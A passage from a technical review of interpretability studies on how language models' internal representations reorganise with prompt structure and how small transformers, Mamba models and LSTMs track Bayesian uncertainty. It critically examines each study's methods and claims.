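where $\bar h$ is the average over the words. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure, 20 times in all. As a control, they removed equally large components in random directions perpendicular to the map.

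In all 15 combinations of model and graph, erasing the map did more harm relative to the control with 16 demonstrations than with none. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of them. The paper interprets this as evidence that demonstrations increase the model's use of the map.

The case looks weaker when the two effects are viewed separately. For Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.12 without demonstrations and by 0.11 with 16. The control, which did random damage, lowered it by 0.22 and 0.05. The comparison therefore changed because random damage became less harmful. The control's effect fell in all 15 combinations, but the effect of erasing the map rose in only eight. With 16 demonstrations, erasing the map was more harmful than the control in nine of the 15.

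A drop of 0.11 in log-probability means the correct answer lost only about a tenth of its probability. But the erasure was incomplete, since a new probe at layer 20 still scored 0.68 afterwards, down from 0.76. The model may therefore depend on the arrangement more than this test could show. The experiments show that the map can be read from Qwen3's representations and give some evidence that it affects the model's answers in the new task, but the effect is small.

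### How far the two studies conflict

In all the studies, open models do badly at the two-step task without demonstrations, but the results differ on whether demonstrations can help. Lepori and colleagues tried them, using three problems in a row on a five-by-five grid, each with a 500-word walk and three example pairs, and accuracy remained poor. However, every problem placed the same words in the same cells, and the prompts contained far fewer examples than the longer prompts of Matsutani and colleagues. The models and walk lengths also differed, so the failure does not contradict the later success.

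For small open models, the conclusion that the map is largely unused needs only a slight correction, because most of their improvement remains when the walk is shuffled. The conclusion does not extend to the strongest models. GPT-6.1-Terra makes good use of the order of the words in a new walk without a long chain of reasoning, since Matsutani and colleagues turned reasoning off and limited replies to 16 tokens. This is the clearest evidence of use, but no one has observed a map in this model, and no one outside the company can inspect its activations.

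### Reasoning models and larger models

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models received walks of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs for the lines. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when given explicit coordinates, so they could apply the rule. They could often say that a walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, though the scoring did not require them to place the words correctly. Telling the models the grid's size and the nature of the task improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

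Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens usually lowered its accuracy, but Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. On a different kind of task, *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) found that only models trained to reason could navigate well from text descriptions of their surroundings, especially after five examples. Conventional chat models scored near zero, even with 70 to 123 billion parameters.

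Model size did matter when the prompt stated the relationships in words. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" to 11 open transformers and asked about relationships the prompt didn't state. Models above roughly ten billion parameters generally answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. This task is easier than the grid task in one respect, because a model can learn how family relationships combine from the many families in its training text.

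The structure inside these models could be read out, and it also affected their answers. Qin and colleagues took the difference between one name's vectors in two family roles, then used it to swap the roles of two people in another prompt. The models answered questions about the family as though the two had changed places. These questions included relationships that the prompt did not state, so the models were also using the structure for inference.

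However, the model seems to have stored mainly the links between items, rather than each item's coordinates on a map. Qin and colleagues compared the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol with one that began "Alice has mother Beth" and continued in the same way. Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first prompt and her sister in the second. They transferred the vectors for the second statement, including the name "Carol", from the second prompt to the first. If Carol's vector contained her place in the whole family, the model should then have treated her as Alice's sister. In most cases it still treated her as a granddaughter, which suggests that her vector recorded only the link to Beth and that the model combined the two links when asked. Some answers did shift towards the transferred position, most clearly in family trees.

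A model could solve the two-steps-right task by looking up a neighbour of the query word and then a neighbour of that neighbour. Shuffling the walk would disrupt this method too, so the results for GPT-6.1-Terra cannot distinguish it from reading positions off a map. Longer moves might separate the two methods, because following links takes more work with each step, while adding an offset to coordinates takes the same work at any distance. Matsutani and colleagues avoided three-step moves because they are substantially harder. That difficulty fits link-following, but it could also arise because a small grid has fewer valid three-step pairs from which to learn the rule.

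## How does the kind of prompt change the geometry?

People more often give a model ordinary prose, an instruction, a few worked examples or some facts to reason about than random walks or lists of neighbouring pairs. These kinds of prompt change the model's representations in different ways. The experiments also measure different vectors. Some follow successive tokens through a text, some compare whole sentences, and others use only the last token before the answer.

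### Paths that straighten

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* treats a text as a path through activation space. If $x_k$ is the residual vector of the $k$-th token at some layer, the path's step and turning angle there are

$$v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k,\qquad c_k=\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert}.$$

The paper defines straightening as the average angle between successive steps at the first layer minus the average at a later one. The measure is based on the idea that a straight path makes the next token easier to predict, because the model could extend the line. The angle is 0° on a straight line and about 90° when successive steps are independent. It is about 120° when the vectors themselves are unrelated and equally long, because each step then partly reverses the previous one.

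In Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers, the paths of 600 story passages straightened most in layers 15 to 25 and less towards the output. Shuffling the words greatly reduced the straightening. The paper says straightness grows with context in natural text, but this experiment varied word order, not the amount of context.

The grid experiment varied how much context came before a new five-word test walk. The model read a walk on a six-by-six grid, and the test walk fell either among the first 64 tokens or among the last 64 of 1,024. In layers 15 to 25, the path through the vectors for the test walk and the two words before it was 0.75 standard deviations straighter in the long context. The participation ratio of these seven vectors fell by 1.37 standard deviations, and PC1 gained variance relative to PC2. On the two-level grid, where each cell stands for a group of similar words, straightness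 rose by 1.16 standard deviations over 2,048 tokens, and by 0.6 for word pairs that had never appeared consecutively.

The paper also reports a larger effect, 1.39 standard deviations, for a second measure, Menger curvature. But the paper rescales every step to length one, which makes this curvature equal to $2\sin(c_k/2)$, so it is the same angle on another scale. The participation ratio is only partly independent evidence, since it is 1 for seven evenly spaced points on a line and about 6 for seven unrelated vectors.

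Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's scores for valid neighbours and 0.87 with the gap between neighbours and other words. These high values are unsurprising, because the correlations are between five averages that all change with context. The paper did not test whether bending the path would harm the predictions.

Neighbour mixing could also straighten a path without any extrapolation. Suppose each word's vector gains a fraction $a$ of the previous word's vector, and the words are unrelated and equally long. The cosine of the turning angle is then

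$$-\frac{(1-a)^2}{1+(1-a)^2+a^2}.$$

The angle falls from 120° with no mixing to about 100° at $a=0.5$ and 90° at $a=1$. To explain the growth with context, the mixing would have to strengthen as the text gets longer, a gap that the mixing account of the map also has.

The results were inconsistent when the prompt contained worked examples. For country–capital pairs, each of the eight examples had three parts: the question ("Q: Latvia"), the formatting before the answer, and the answer ("Riga"). The question became 2.18 standard deviations less straight after the first example, then stayed about the same. The formatting became steadily straighter, while the answer's straightness did not change. With riddles, eight examples made the list of answer options 1.8 standard deviations straighter but the answer 1.0 less straight.

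The paper infers that models use different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for mapping questions to answers. That is plausible, but the measure may be poorly suited to short answers, because an angle needs three successive vectors and an answer like "Riga" is only a token or two long.

### Demonstrations and instructions

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, studied worked examples with a method that does not depend on the path between tokens. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, neither trained to follow instructions, to sort sentences into five emotions. An instruction prompt named the task and the categories, and a demonstration prompt gave 1 to 40 labelled sentences. For each test sentence, they recorded the residual vector averaged over the sentence's tokens and the vector of the prompt's last token. For each kind of vector, the sentences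 in one category form a cloud.

Their main measure, manifold capacity, describes how easily flat boundaries separate these clouds. They project the vectors onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions, and find the number of dimensions $D^*$ around which separating one category from the rest starts to fail. For $P$ categories the capacity is $P/D^*$, so a higher capacity means the categories can be separated in fewer dimensions.

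In the sentence averages, demonstrations raised capacity in the early and middle layers and lowered each cloud's participation ratio. The instruction had little effect on either measure. Demonstrations had similar effects whether their labels were the correct emotion words, arbitrary letters or consistently swapped words, all of which group the examples in the same way. Labelling the examples by topic instead still made the emotion clouds easier to separate, but less so. The sentence vectors therefore respond mainly to the example sentences and secondarily to how the labels group them.

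At the last token, the instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 onwards, and demonstrations raised it further. But as with the graph maps, a well-organised representation did not guarantee a correct answer. The instruction gave more accurate answers than five or fewer demonstrations did. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the prompt contained, while the final layer's capacity hardly varied. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's output layer, which reads fixed directions and may miss a separation that lies along other directions.

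A lower participation ratio also doesn't show that a prompt has helped. In the last-token vectors, demonstrations of a different task reduced the dimension of the emotion clouds too, but in the late layers they made the clouds harder to separate. The difference came from how the clouds were arranged relative to one another, which the participation ratio of each cloud doesn't measure.

Good performance doesn't require the change in the middle layers either. Kirsanov and colleagues trained a few artificial input vectors, called a soft prompt, to make the model perform the task. Soft prompts outperformed demonstrations but mainly affected the later layers.

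### Labels taken from the model's own vectors

A model may already know what "joy" means, which makes it hard to tell what it learned from the examples. To reduce this problem, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, defined the labels from the model's own activations. They averaged the residual vectors of each sentence at a chosen layer to get $h_i$, picked a direction $w$, and set

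$$y_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot h_i>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model then received up to 500 labeled sentences and predicted the label of each new one. The main experiment used sentences about everyday morality and eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One direction was the best linear predictor of the dataset's moral labels, and the others were principal components ranging from PC1 to PC512.

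Accuracy rose with the number of examples, but much faster and further for the moral direction and for PC1, PC2, PC4 and PC8 than for PC32, PC128 and PC512. The models could learn a rule from examples when it followed a major difference between sentences but mostly failed when it followed a minor one, even though both kinds of rule were equally simple in terms of the vectors.

Xiong and colleagues also measured the capacity, radius and dimension of the two classes of sentence averages in the final layer. With more examples, capacity rose while radius and dimension fell for the easy directions, but all three changed little for the hard ones. Across models, layers, directions and numbers of examples, accuracy correlated with capacity (0.83) and dimension (−0.87). The correlations were weaker (0.52 and −0.58) for one model, Qwen3-4B, across five datasets.

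Part of this relationship follows from how the task defines its classes. Even before the model has learned anything, the class averages are much farther apart when the classes are split along PC1 than when they are split along PC512. The growth with more examples is better evidence of learning. But showing that learning a particular rule causes this growth would also require grouping the sentences by PC1 in prompts whose labels follow PC512. Kirsanov and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured emotion clouds under topic labels.

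To find out how the models learn, Xiong and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to the same final-layer vectors. A prototype learner, which keeps one average vector per class and chooses the nearer average, predicted the models' answers best. Some of the more flexible rules, which adjust a linear boundary after each example, solved the task more accurately but matched the models' answers less closely. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models compress the examples into a summary of each class.

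A prototype learner would also struggle with minor directions, which ties the two findings together. Suppose the sentence vectors are roughly Gaussian with variances $\lambda_j$ along their principal components, and the labels follow component $k$. After $n$ examples, the difference between the class averages contains the true direction plus sampling noise along every other component. When the learner compares a new sentence with the averages, the ratio of useful signal to noise is about

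$$0.8\,\sqrt n\;\frac{\lambda_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\ne k}\lambda_j^2}} .$$

If one minor component has a tenth of another's variance, it needs about a hundred times as many examples to reach the same ratio. This calculation assumes an idealised learner, and the models' labels often came from an earlier layer than the vectors the learning rules used. Still, it explains why 500 examples could be plenty for PC1 and far too few for PC512.

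### Facts arranged by order of mention

A prompt can also impose an arrangement that has nothing to do with the words' meanings or with a pattern to be learned. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one person. Zhou recorded the residual vector of the prompt's last token in a middle-to-late layer and proposed that it has the form

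$$h(C,q)=c_C+a_p+\varepsilon .$$

Here $c_C$ depends on the context, $a_p$ depends only on whether the question concerns the first, second or a later fact, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Zhou calls $a_p$ the fact's address.

Zhou isolated the addresses by subtracting the average over all questions about the same list from each question vector. On lists whose names had not been used to estimate the addresses, the order of mention explained 66% of the remaining variance in Qwen2.5-7B, 49% in Llama-3.1-8B and 29% in Gemma-3-4B. The identity of the person named in the question explained none of it. When one fact had two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple", the question vectors for later facts followed the number of facts rather than names in at least 96% of cases.

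Four addresses can span at most three dimensions, but lists with different names share the same three-dimensional subspace. This subspace held 69% of the squared length of the changes between questions in Qwen, 52% in Llama and 33% in Gemma, compared with 0.1% for a random subspace.

The addresses also affect the answers. Zhou averaged the change in the last token's vector between questions about one fact and questions about another, then added that average to the last token's vector in a new list. With four facts to choose from, Qwen switched to the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. A random change of equal length almost never had this effect. This is stronger evidence that the models use the addresses than any that exists for the graph maps, because the added vector contains no word from the new list and so cannot supply the answer directly.

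In lists of up to eight facts, the first address is far from the others, and the later ones are close together. The added change reaches these later addresses less reliably. This arrangement exists only in the middle layers. The early layers mainly encode the person in the question, and the last ones encode the answer.

### A rule that redefines the week

In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave the model an explicit new order for familiar words, with a rule such as "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, ...". For each day, they took the last token's vector three-quarters of the way through the model and averaged it over many questions that mentioned that day. They then measured the rank correlation of the distances between these averages with the distances on each ring.

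In Gemma-4-31B the correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the ordinary week, and in Qwen3.5-27B it was 0.67 and −0.01. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B the correlation was higher for the ordinary week (0.44) than for the stated order (0.10).

This seems to contradict the random-pair experiment of Park and colleagues, in which the ordinary order of the week still dominated, but the choice of vector could account for much of the disagreement. Park and colleagues averaged the vectors of the weekday tokens themselves. When David and Fomin tracked the geometry through the sentence, they too found the ordinary order at the weekday token, and the stated order appeared only by the end. The models and the form of the prompt also differed between the two studies.

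The rule also changes how many directions the averages occupy. David and Fomin arranged the same seven days in a cycle, an open line or a family tree with one root, two children and four grandchildren:

| Stated structure | Participation ratio, Gemma-4-31B | Participation ratio, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Line | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Tree | 1.8 | 2.1 |

An even ring in a plane would have a ratio of 2, so the cycle uses more directions than its shape requires. Without a rule, the ratio was 4.8 in Gemma and 5.0 in Qwen, but those figures come from the weekday tokens and are not a fair baseline.

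In the tree, the days lie in bands according to their distance from the root, and David and Fomin claim no more than that. The low figure does not mean that the model reproduced the tree faithfully. In a tree this small, the bands also match the words' roles in the rule. The root appears only as a parent, the middle days as both parents and children, and the rest only as children, so a model that represented these roles would produce the same bands.

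The ring could also reflect order of mention, since a numbered list gives the days in the stated order. List position alone would produce an open line, and Gemma's representations roughly formed one when the rule omitted the link from the last day back to the first. The two end days were then 2.09 times as far apart as a typical adjacent pair. Adding the link reduced this ratio to 1.09, whereas merely naming the two days together left it at 2.19. Gemma's ring therefore depends on the stated relation as well as on list position. The link had a weaker effect in Qwen, where it reduced the ratio from 1.96 to 1.36.

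David and Fomin argue that the models use this map. When they replaced one day's vector with another's, the large models named the day that followed the replacement in whichever order applied. The experiment shows that the day's identity matters and the context supplies the order. But a model that looked up the day in the list and copied the next entry would behave the same way. Direct answers also became less accurate for two or more steps, which fits a model that follows links one at a time.

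### Successful and unsuccessful sessions on one task

While the comparisons so far change the prompt, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, kept the task fixed and compared sessions in which the model had worked out the task's hidden structure with sessions in which it had not. Each session used four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", and the model had to answer "left" or "right" to each. After every trial, the text showed the correct response and its reward. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four correct responses reversed without warning.

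After a reversal, a model that learns each word separately has to see all four words again, while a model that has inferred two hidden contexts can switch its answers to the other three after seeing only one. Zeng and Wang counted a session as successful if the model's first answers to those three words after each reversal were right significantly more often than chance.

They recorded hidden states just before the response and averaged them for each word in each context. One measure is how well a classifier trained to tell the contexts apart on two words works on the other two. Another, parallelism, is the average cosine between different words' shifts from one context to the other. They calculated the same measures for word identity across contexts.

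| Measure | Unsuccessful sessions | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity, accuracy in the other context | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word identity, parallelism | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Context, accuracy on the other words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context, parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |

Only the two measures of context changed significantly, most clearly in the higher layers. If the shift were identical for all four words, the eight averages would span four dimensions instead of up to seven. A more parallel arrangement is therefore closer to being four-dimensional, although a value of 0.495 is still far from fully parallel.

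The sessions came from 11 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithm of size and the success rate. Some of the contrast between successful and unsuccessful sessions may therefore reflect model size. The cut-off for success is also strict, since a session with 12 reversals needs at least ten correct first answers.

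When Zeng and Wang trained the models further, only to make the shifts more parallel, the share of successful sessions rose from 16% to 43%. This is some evidence that more parallel shifts help the models succeed. However, this training has to use the hidden context of each trial, so it may also have taught the models to recognise the contexts.

### Which prompts change what

Most of these results fit one of three groups, provided that each one stays attached to the vectors it describes.

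| Effect | Prompt | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Adds structure | Facts in a list | last token, for each question |
| Adds structure | Stated cycle | last token, averaged for each word |
| Adds structure | Hidden contexts, in successful sessions | state before the response, averaged by word and context |
| Compresses variance | Long grid walk | seven successive tokens |
| Compresses variance | Demonstrations | sentence averages and last tokens within a category |
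| Compresses variance | Labels along a major direction | sentence averages within a class |
| Changes little | Instruction | sentence averages |
| Changes little | Labels along a minor direction | sentence averages within a class |
| Changes little | Country–capital examples | successive tokens of the answer |

A prompt can belong to two groups at once. For example, a long random walk compresses the path of a few successive tokens and also adds a map to the word means. Similarly, the stated line and tree each add structure and leave the averages with few directions.

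Length could explain part of the contrast between demonstrations and instructions. Forty labelled sentences are many times longer than one instruction, and they also contain vocabulary similar to the test sentence's. The topic-label prompts show that the example sentences matter even when their labels concern another task, but not whether equally long text of another kind would have the same effect.

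Context length may also explain the contrast between grid walks and worked examples. Eight country–capital pairs take up well under a hundred tokens, close to the length of the short grid context, in which paths had not yet straightened. Riddles are longer, so length is less likely to explain their result. Repetition could also explain the contrast. In a grid walk of 1,024 tokens, each of the 36 words appears about 28 times, whereas a capital usually appears once in the worked examples. Paths in the worked examples did straighten over the formatting and the lists of options, which repeat from one example to the next.

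The comparison between major and minor directions is much better controlled, because Xiong and colleagues drew the sentences from the same pool and changed only the labels. Zhou's comparison is controlled even more tightly, because the two questions about a list differ by one name and the facts rotate through every position. David and Fomin kept the seven days but changed the rule's wording and length along with its structure. Restricting prompts to a single subject would bring back the vocabulary problem, because narrower subjects usually use fewer distinct words.

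## How do small transformers, Mamba models and LSTMs represent uncertainty when the correct probabilities are known?

For most prompts, no one can calculate how uncertain a model should be about the next word. A representation that varies with the model's uncertainty could therefore reflect sound reasoning from the prompt or a consistent mistake. To tell these apart, researchers train small models on artificial tasks simple enough that they can calculate the posterior exactly. The posterior is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing the evidence so far. Researchers can compare it with the model's predictions and activations.

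Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call tasks with known correct probabilities "Bayesian wind tunnels". They trained transformers, Mamba models, LSTMs and multilayer perceptrons of similar size, with about 2.7 million parameters for most tasks. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older recurrent design that carries a fixed-size state from token to token and uses learned gates to control how much of it to keep. A multilayer perceptron has neither attention nor a running state, so it received the whole context as one input.

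### Two tasks with exact answers

In the first task, each sequence hides a random one-to-one mapping between symbols. The model sees pairs from the mapping one at a time and has to predict the partner of the next symbol. Suppose there are ten symbols and the model has seen three pairs. A fourth symbol can't share a partner with any of the first three, so seven partners remain, all equally likely. The entropy of the correct prediction is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81 bits. After $k$ different pairs from $V$ symbols, it is

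$$H=\log_2(V-k).$$

The experiments used 20 symbols, which allow about $2.4\times10^{18}$ mappings, far too many for a model to memorise.

The second task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. There were five states and five symbols. Every sequence had new probabilities for the moves ($T$) and the symbols ($E$), which a short header described, and the model had to give the probability of each hidden state after each symbol. The exact answer comes from repeating one update:

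$$q_t(s)=\sum_r p_{t-1}(r)\,T(r\to s),\qquad p_t(s)=\frac{q_t(s)\,E(o_t\mid s)}{\sum_r q_t(r)\,E(o_t\mid r)}.$$

Here $p_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ after $t$ symbols. The first formula adjusts the old belief for a possible change of state, and the second adds the evidence from the new symbol $o_t$. Uncertainty can go up as well as down in this task. For example, if there are two states that each persist with probability 0.9, and the belief in the first is 0.8, the possible change lowers that belief to $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. If the next symbol is five times as likely under the first state as under the second, the belief then rises to about 0.93.

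Aggarwal and colleagues score a model by the average gap, in bits, between the entropy of its prediction and the entropy of the posterior. Matching the entropy at every position is necessary for correct inference but does not prove it, although they treat it as proof. In the ten-symbol example, a model that gave probability 1/7 to any seven symbols would have the right entropy, even if some of those symbols had already been used. For the transformer on the mapping task, they also compared the full distributions, which agreed to within 0.01 nats (a unit like the bit, based on natural logarithms).

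### Which architectures match the posterior?

A third task tests memory. The model is given 64 cue-target pairs, then one of the cues again, and has to output its target.

| Architecture | Mapping, error in bits | Hidden state, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

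Aggarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three abilities, one for each task. The first is accumulating evidence about something fixed, such as the set of partners already used. The second is updating a belief about something that changes, such as a hidden state. The third is retrieving a stored item by its content. On their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two and is slow at the third, LSTMs have only the first, and multilayer perceptrons have none.

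The differences between successful and failed cells in the table are large, and for Mamba and the LSTM they held up over five training runs. It is less certain which of the two successful architectures is better on the hidden-state task. Mamba had half the transformer's error, but another transformer of almost the same size, with settings tuned for the task, had an error of 0.000075 bits. That is over 600 times smaller than the error of the transformer in the table, so the settings affected the error far more than the choice between the two architectures did. The tuned transformer trained on sequences of 20 observations but also worked on longer ones, with an error of 0.029 bits at 50 observations.

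The first and third abilities are also hard to distinguish, because the paper describes the mapping task in two conflicting ways. In its description of the set-up, a symbol never appears twice as a query, but in its description of individual sequences, entropy drops to nearly zero when an earlier symbol reappears. The multilayer perceptron's reported error of about 1.85 bits suggests that the second description is right. A model that always gave equal probability to all 20 symbols would have about that error if each query were drawn at random with repeats allowed, but its average error over 19 predictions without repeats would be about 1.11 bits.

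With random draws, about a third of the queries would be repeats, which a model has to answer by retrieving the partner it saw earlier (retrieval by content). If the LSTM was trained on such sequences, its error of 0.009 bits means that it could do this with up to 18 stored pairs, and its failure with 64 pairs would reflect a limit on capacity or training rather than an inability to do this at all. Aggarwal and colleagues say that their results describe what each architecture achieved under their training procedure, not the best it could achieve.

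### A low-dimensional representation without the right answer

The hidden-state task lets us compare the networks' geometry directly, because Mamba succeeded at it and the LSTM failed. Aggarwal and colleagues ran PCA on each network's final-layer vectors and tried to predict the exact entropy from them with a linear regression. They report the fit as $R^2$, the share of the variation in entropy that the regression explains.

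| Final layer | PC1 share | $R^2$ for entropy | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 21.9% | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 92.3% | 0.004 | 0.411 |

The LSTM's vectors lie close to a line, but position along that line is almost unrelated to the correct uncertainty. Mamba's vectors spread over many directions, yet its answers are nearly correct. A low-dimensional representation, as measured by a high PC1 share, is therefore not by itself evidence that a model is doing inference.

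Representing a belief over five states takes four dimensions, because the probabilities sum to one. If Mamba's vectors were a linear image of that belief, they would vary in at most four directions, and PC1 would hold at least 25% of the variance. PC1 holds only 21.9%, so the vectors vary in at least five directions and contain something besides the current belief. This is expected, because the network also has to track the sequence's own transition and emission probabilities.

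The $R^2$ values are harder to interpret than the PC1 shares, because a network that stored the five probabilities perfectly, and nothing else, would have an $R^2$ of 0 for entropy. With two states, entropy is zero when the belief is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5, so the best straight-line fit over a symmetric set of beliefs is flat. The same holds for five states that play interchangeable roles across sequences, as they do here. Mamba's $R^2$ of 0.40 therefore shows that its vectors also represent confidence more directly. The LSTM's 0.004 would be compatible with a perfect belief, but the error in its answers shows that it did not have one.

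Mamba's final-layer vectors also form five clusters, one for each most likely hidden state, which Aggarwal and colleagues describe as the network discovering the corners of the space of beliefs. The clusters are weak evidence about how the network reached its answers, because it was trained to identify the hidden state and its output layer computes a score for each state linearly from these vectors. Vectors with different answers therefore have to be separable for the output to be right.

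### Does the curve follow entropy or position?

In the best-known geometric result from these experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues plotted the transformer's attention outputs on the mapping task along their leading principal components, and the points formed a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, a companion paper by the same three researchers (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), reports that the first principal component explains 84% to 90% of the variance and has a correlation above 0.9 with entropy. The researchers also looked for an entropy axis in pretrained models, using the 75 prompt vectors described earlier.

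Each point on the curve is a weighted average of value vectors, and it is unclear from the caption whether that average comes from one head or the whole layer. A more serious problem is that the mapping task ties entropy to position. If queries never repeat, the entropy at the fourth query is $\log_2 17$ in every sequence. Any curve ordered by position would then also be ordered by entropy, and the transformer receives position directly, through a learned vector for each position.

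Repeated queries weaken the link between position and entropy but do not remove it. After ten random draws, a new symbol has about 12 possible partners, give or take one, so position alone would predict its entropy to within about 0.1 bits. Repeated queries can still help separate the two, because at the same position a repeated symbol has an entropy of zero and a new one has several bits. The repeated queries should all sit at the low-entropy end of the curve if it follows entropy, and beside new queries at the same positions if it follows position. The published plots colour the points by entropy and do not make this comparison.

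The curve cannot represent the whole posterior. Two sequences with the same entropy can have used up different sets of partners and so need different predictions, and the transformer makes the right prediction for each. The information about which partners remain must therefore lie in directions that the curve does not capture.

In a later version of the task, entropy no longer depends only on position. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, number 16 symbols from 0 to 15 and randomly choose one of two types of mapping for each sequence, with equal probability. One type is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The other is a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps around at 16. If the first three pairs all fit one rotation, the probability that the sequence uses a rotation rises from 0.5 to 0.995, because an arbitrary mapping would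 rarely produce this pattern. The entropy of the next prediction is then only 0.056 bits. If the three pairs don't fit a rotation, the entropy at the same position is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this task with an average error of 0.12 bits, so it must have used the pairs themselves, not just their number. The error was only about 0.01 bits when the special mappings swapped symbols in pairs, so that if A goes to B, B goes to A. Dalal and colleagues measured these errors in the model's outputs. Repeating the PCA on this task would show whether the activations form a curve that follows entropy when position cannot explain it.

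In the same task, the transformer failed to recognise rotations when the symbols had new, arbitrary names in each sequence and a header gave their order. Its error was 1.28 bits, and models over a hundred times larger also failed. The transformer still recognised the swapping rule, which needs no arithmetic. In a separate test, one model learned to read a similar header perfectly, but another that had to combine the header with arithmetic was right only 18.6% of the time. The hidden-state task also requires a network to read a header and then calculate with it, so the LSTM may have failed there because it could not combine the two steps, rather than because it could not maintain a belief as the hidden state changes.

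### How training might produce this geometry

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* tries to explain why training would produce these patterns. It analyses a single attention head, with weights $\alpha_{ij}$, attention scores $s_{ij}$ (the scaled products of query and key) and value vectors $v_j$. Let $L$ be the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are, and $u_i$ the direction in which moving the head's output at position $i$ would increase the loss fastest. Each value then has a harmfulness $b_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$ for that position. The chain rule gives

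$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij}-\sum_m\alpha_{im}b_{im}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\sum_i\alpha_{ij}\,u_i .$$

Training moves against these gradients. The first equation implies that attention shifts towards values that are less harmful than average, and the second implies that each value changes to suit the positions that attend to it most. These changes reinforce each other, because a position attends more to a value that suits it, and that value then changes to suit the position better.

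Agarwal and colleagues compare this loop to expectation–maximisation, a clustering method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. Attention corresponds to the assignments and the values to the centres. In their account, attention settles early, and the values keep adjusting until they lie along a curve. This agrees with their results on the mapping task, where the attention patterns hardly changed between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, while the low-entropy points spread from a tight clump into a curve and the late predictions improved.

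A small calculation shows one reason why attention might settle first. With only two positions to attend to, the first equation becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{i1}}=\alpha_{i1}\,\alpha_{i2}\,(b_{i1}-b_{i2}).$$

The product of the two attention weights is 0.25 when attention is evenly split and about 0.01 when the split is 99 to 1. At the 99 to 1 split, the attention scores therefore change about 25 times more slowly for the same difference in harmfulness, but the value with the larger weight still receives almost the full error signal.

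The equations are exact, but they hold for any attention head on any task, so they do not imply that the values will end up on a one-dimensional curve or be ordered along it by entropy. The paper's simulations do not settle this either. In the main one, a single head predicted the next symbol in a sequence drawn from eight symbols, where each symbol had a 30% chance of repeating. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 20% with ordinary training and 24% with training that changed the values ten times faster. Repeating the previous symbol would be right 30% of the time, though noise in the inputs partly hid that symbol. Under ordinary training, the predictions had an average entropy of 2.077 nats, almost the same as the 2.079 of a uniform guess. The simulation therefore compares a head that had learned very little with one that had learned slightly more.

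The paper also says why LSTMs should fail. It argues that attention and Mamba route information according to its content, whereas an LSTM's gates see only the current input and the previous state. But Mamba's controls see even less, since they depend on the current input alone. The two recurrences also have similar forms. In an LSTM, the stored state after token $i$ is

$$c_i=\sum_{j\le i}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}f_k\Big)\,\iota_j\,g_j ,$$

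where $f_k$ is the share of the state kept at step $k$, $\iota_j$ the share of new content admitted and $g_j$ that content. In Mamba, too, the influence of token $j$ is a product of factors that later tokens control. The definition of content-based routing therefore does not separate the network that failed from the one that succeeded.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

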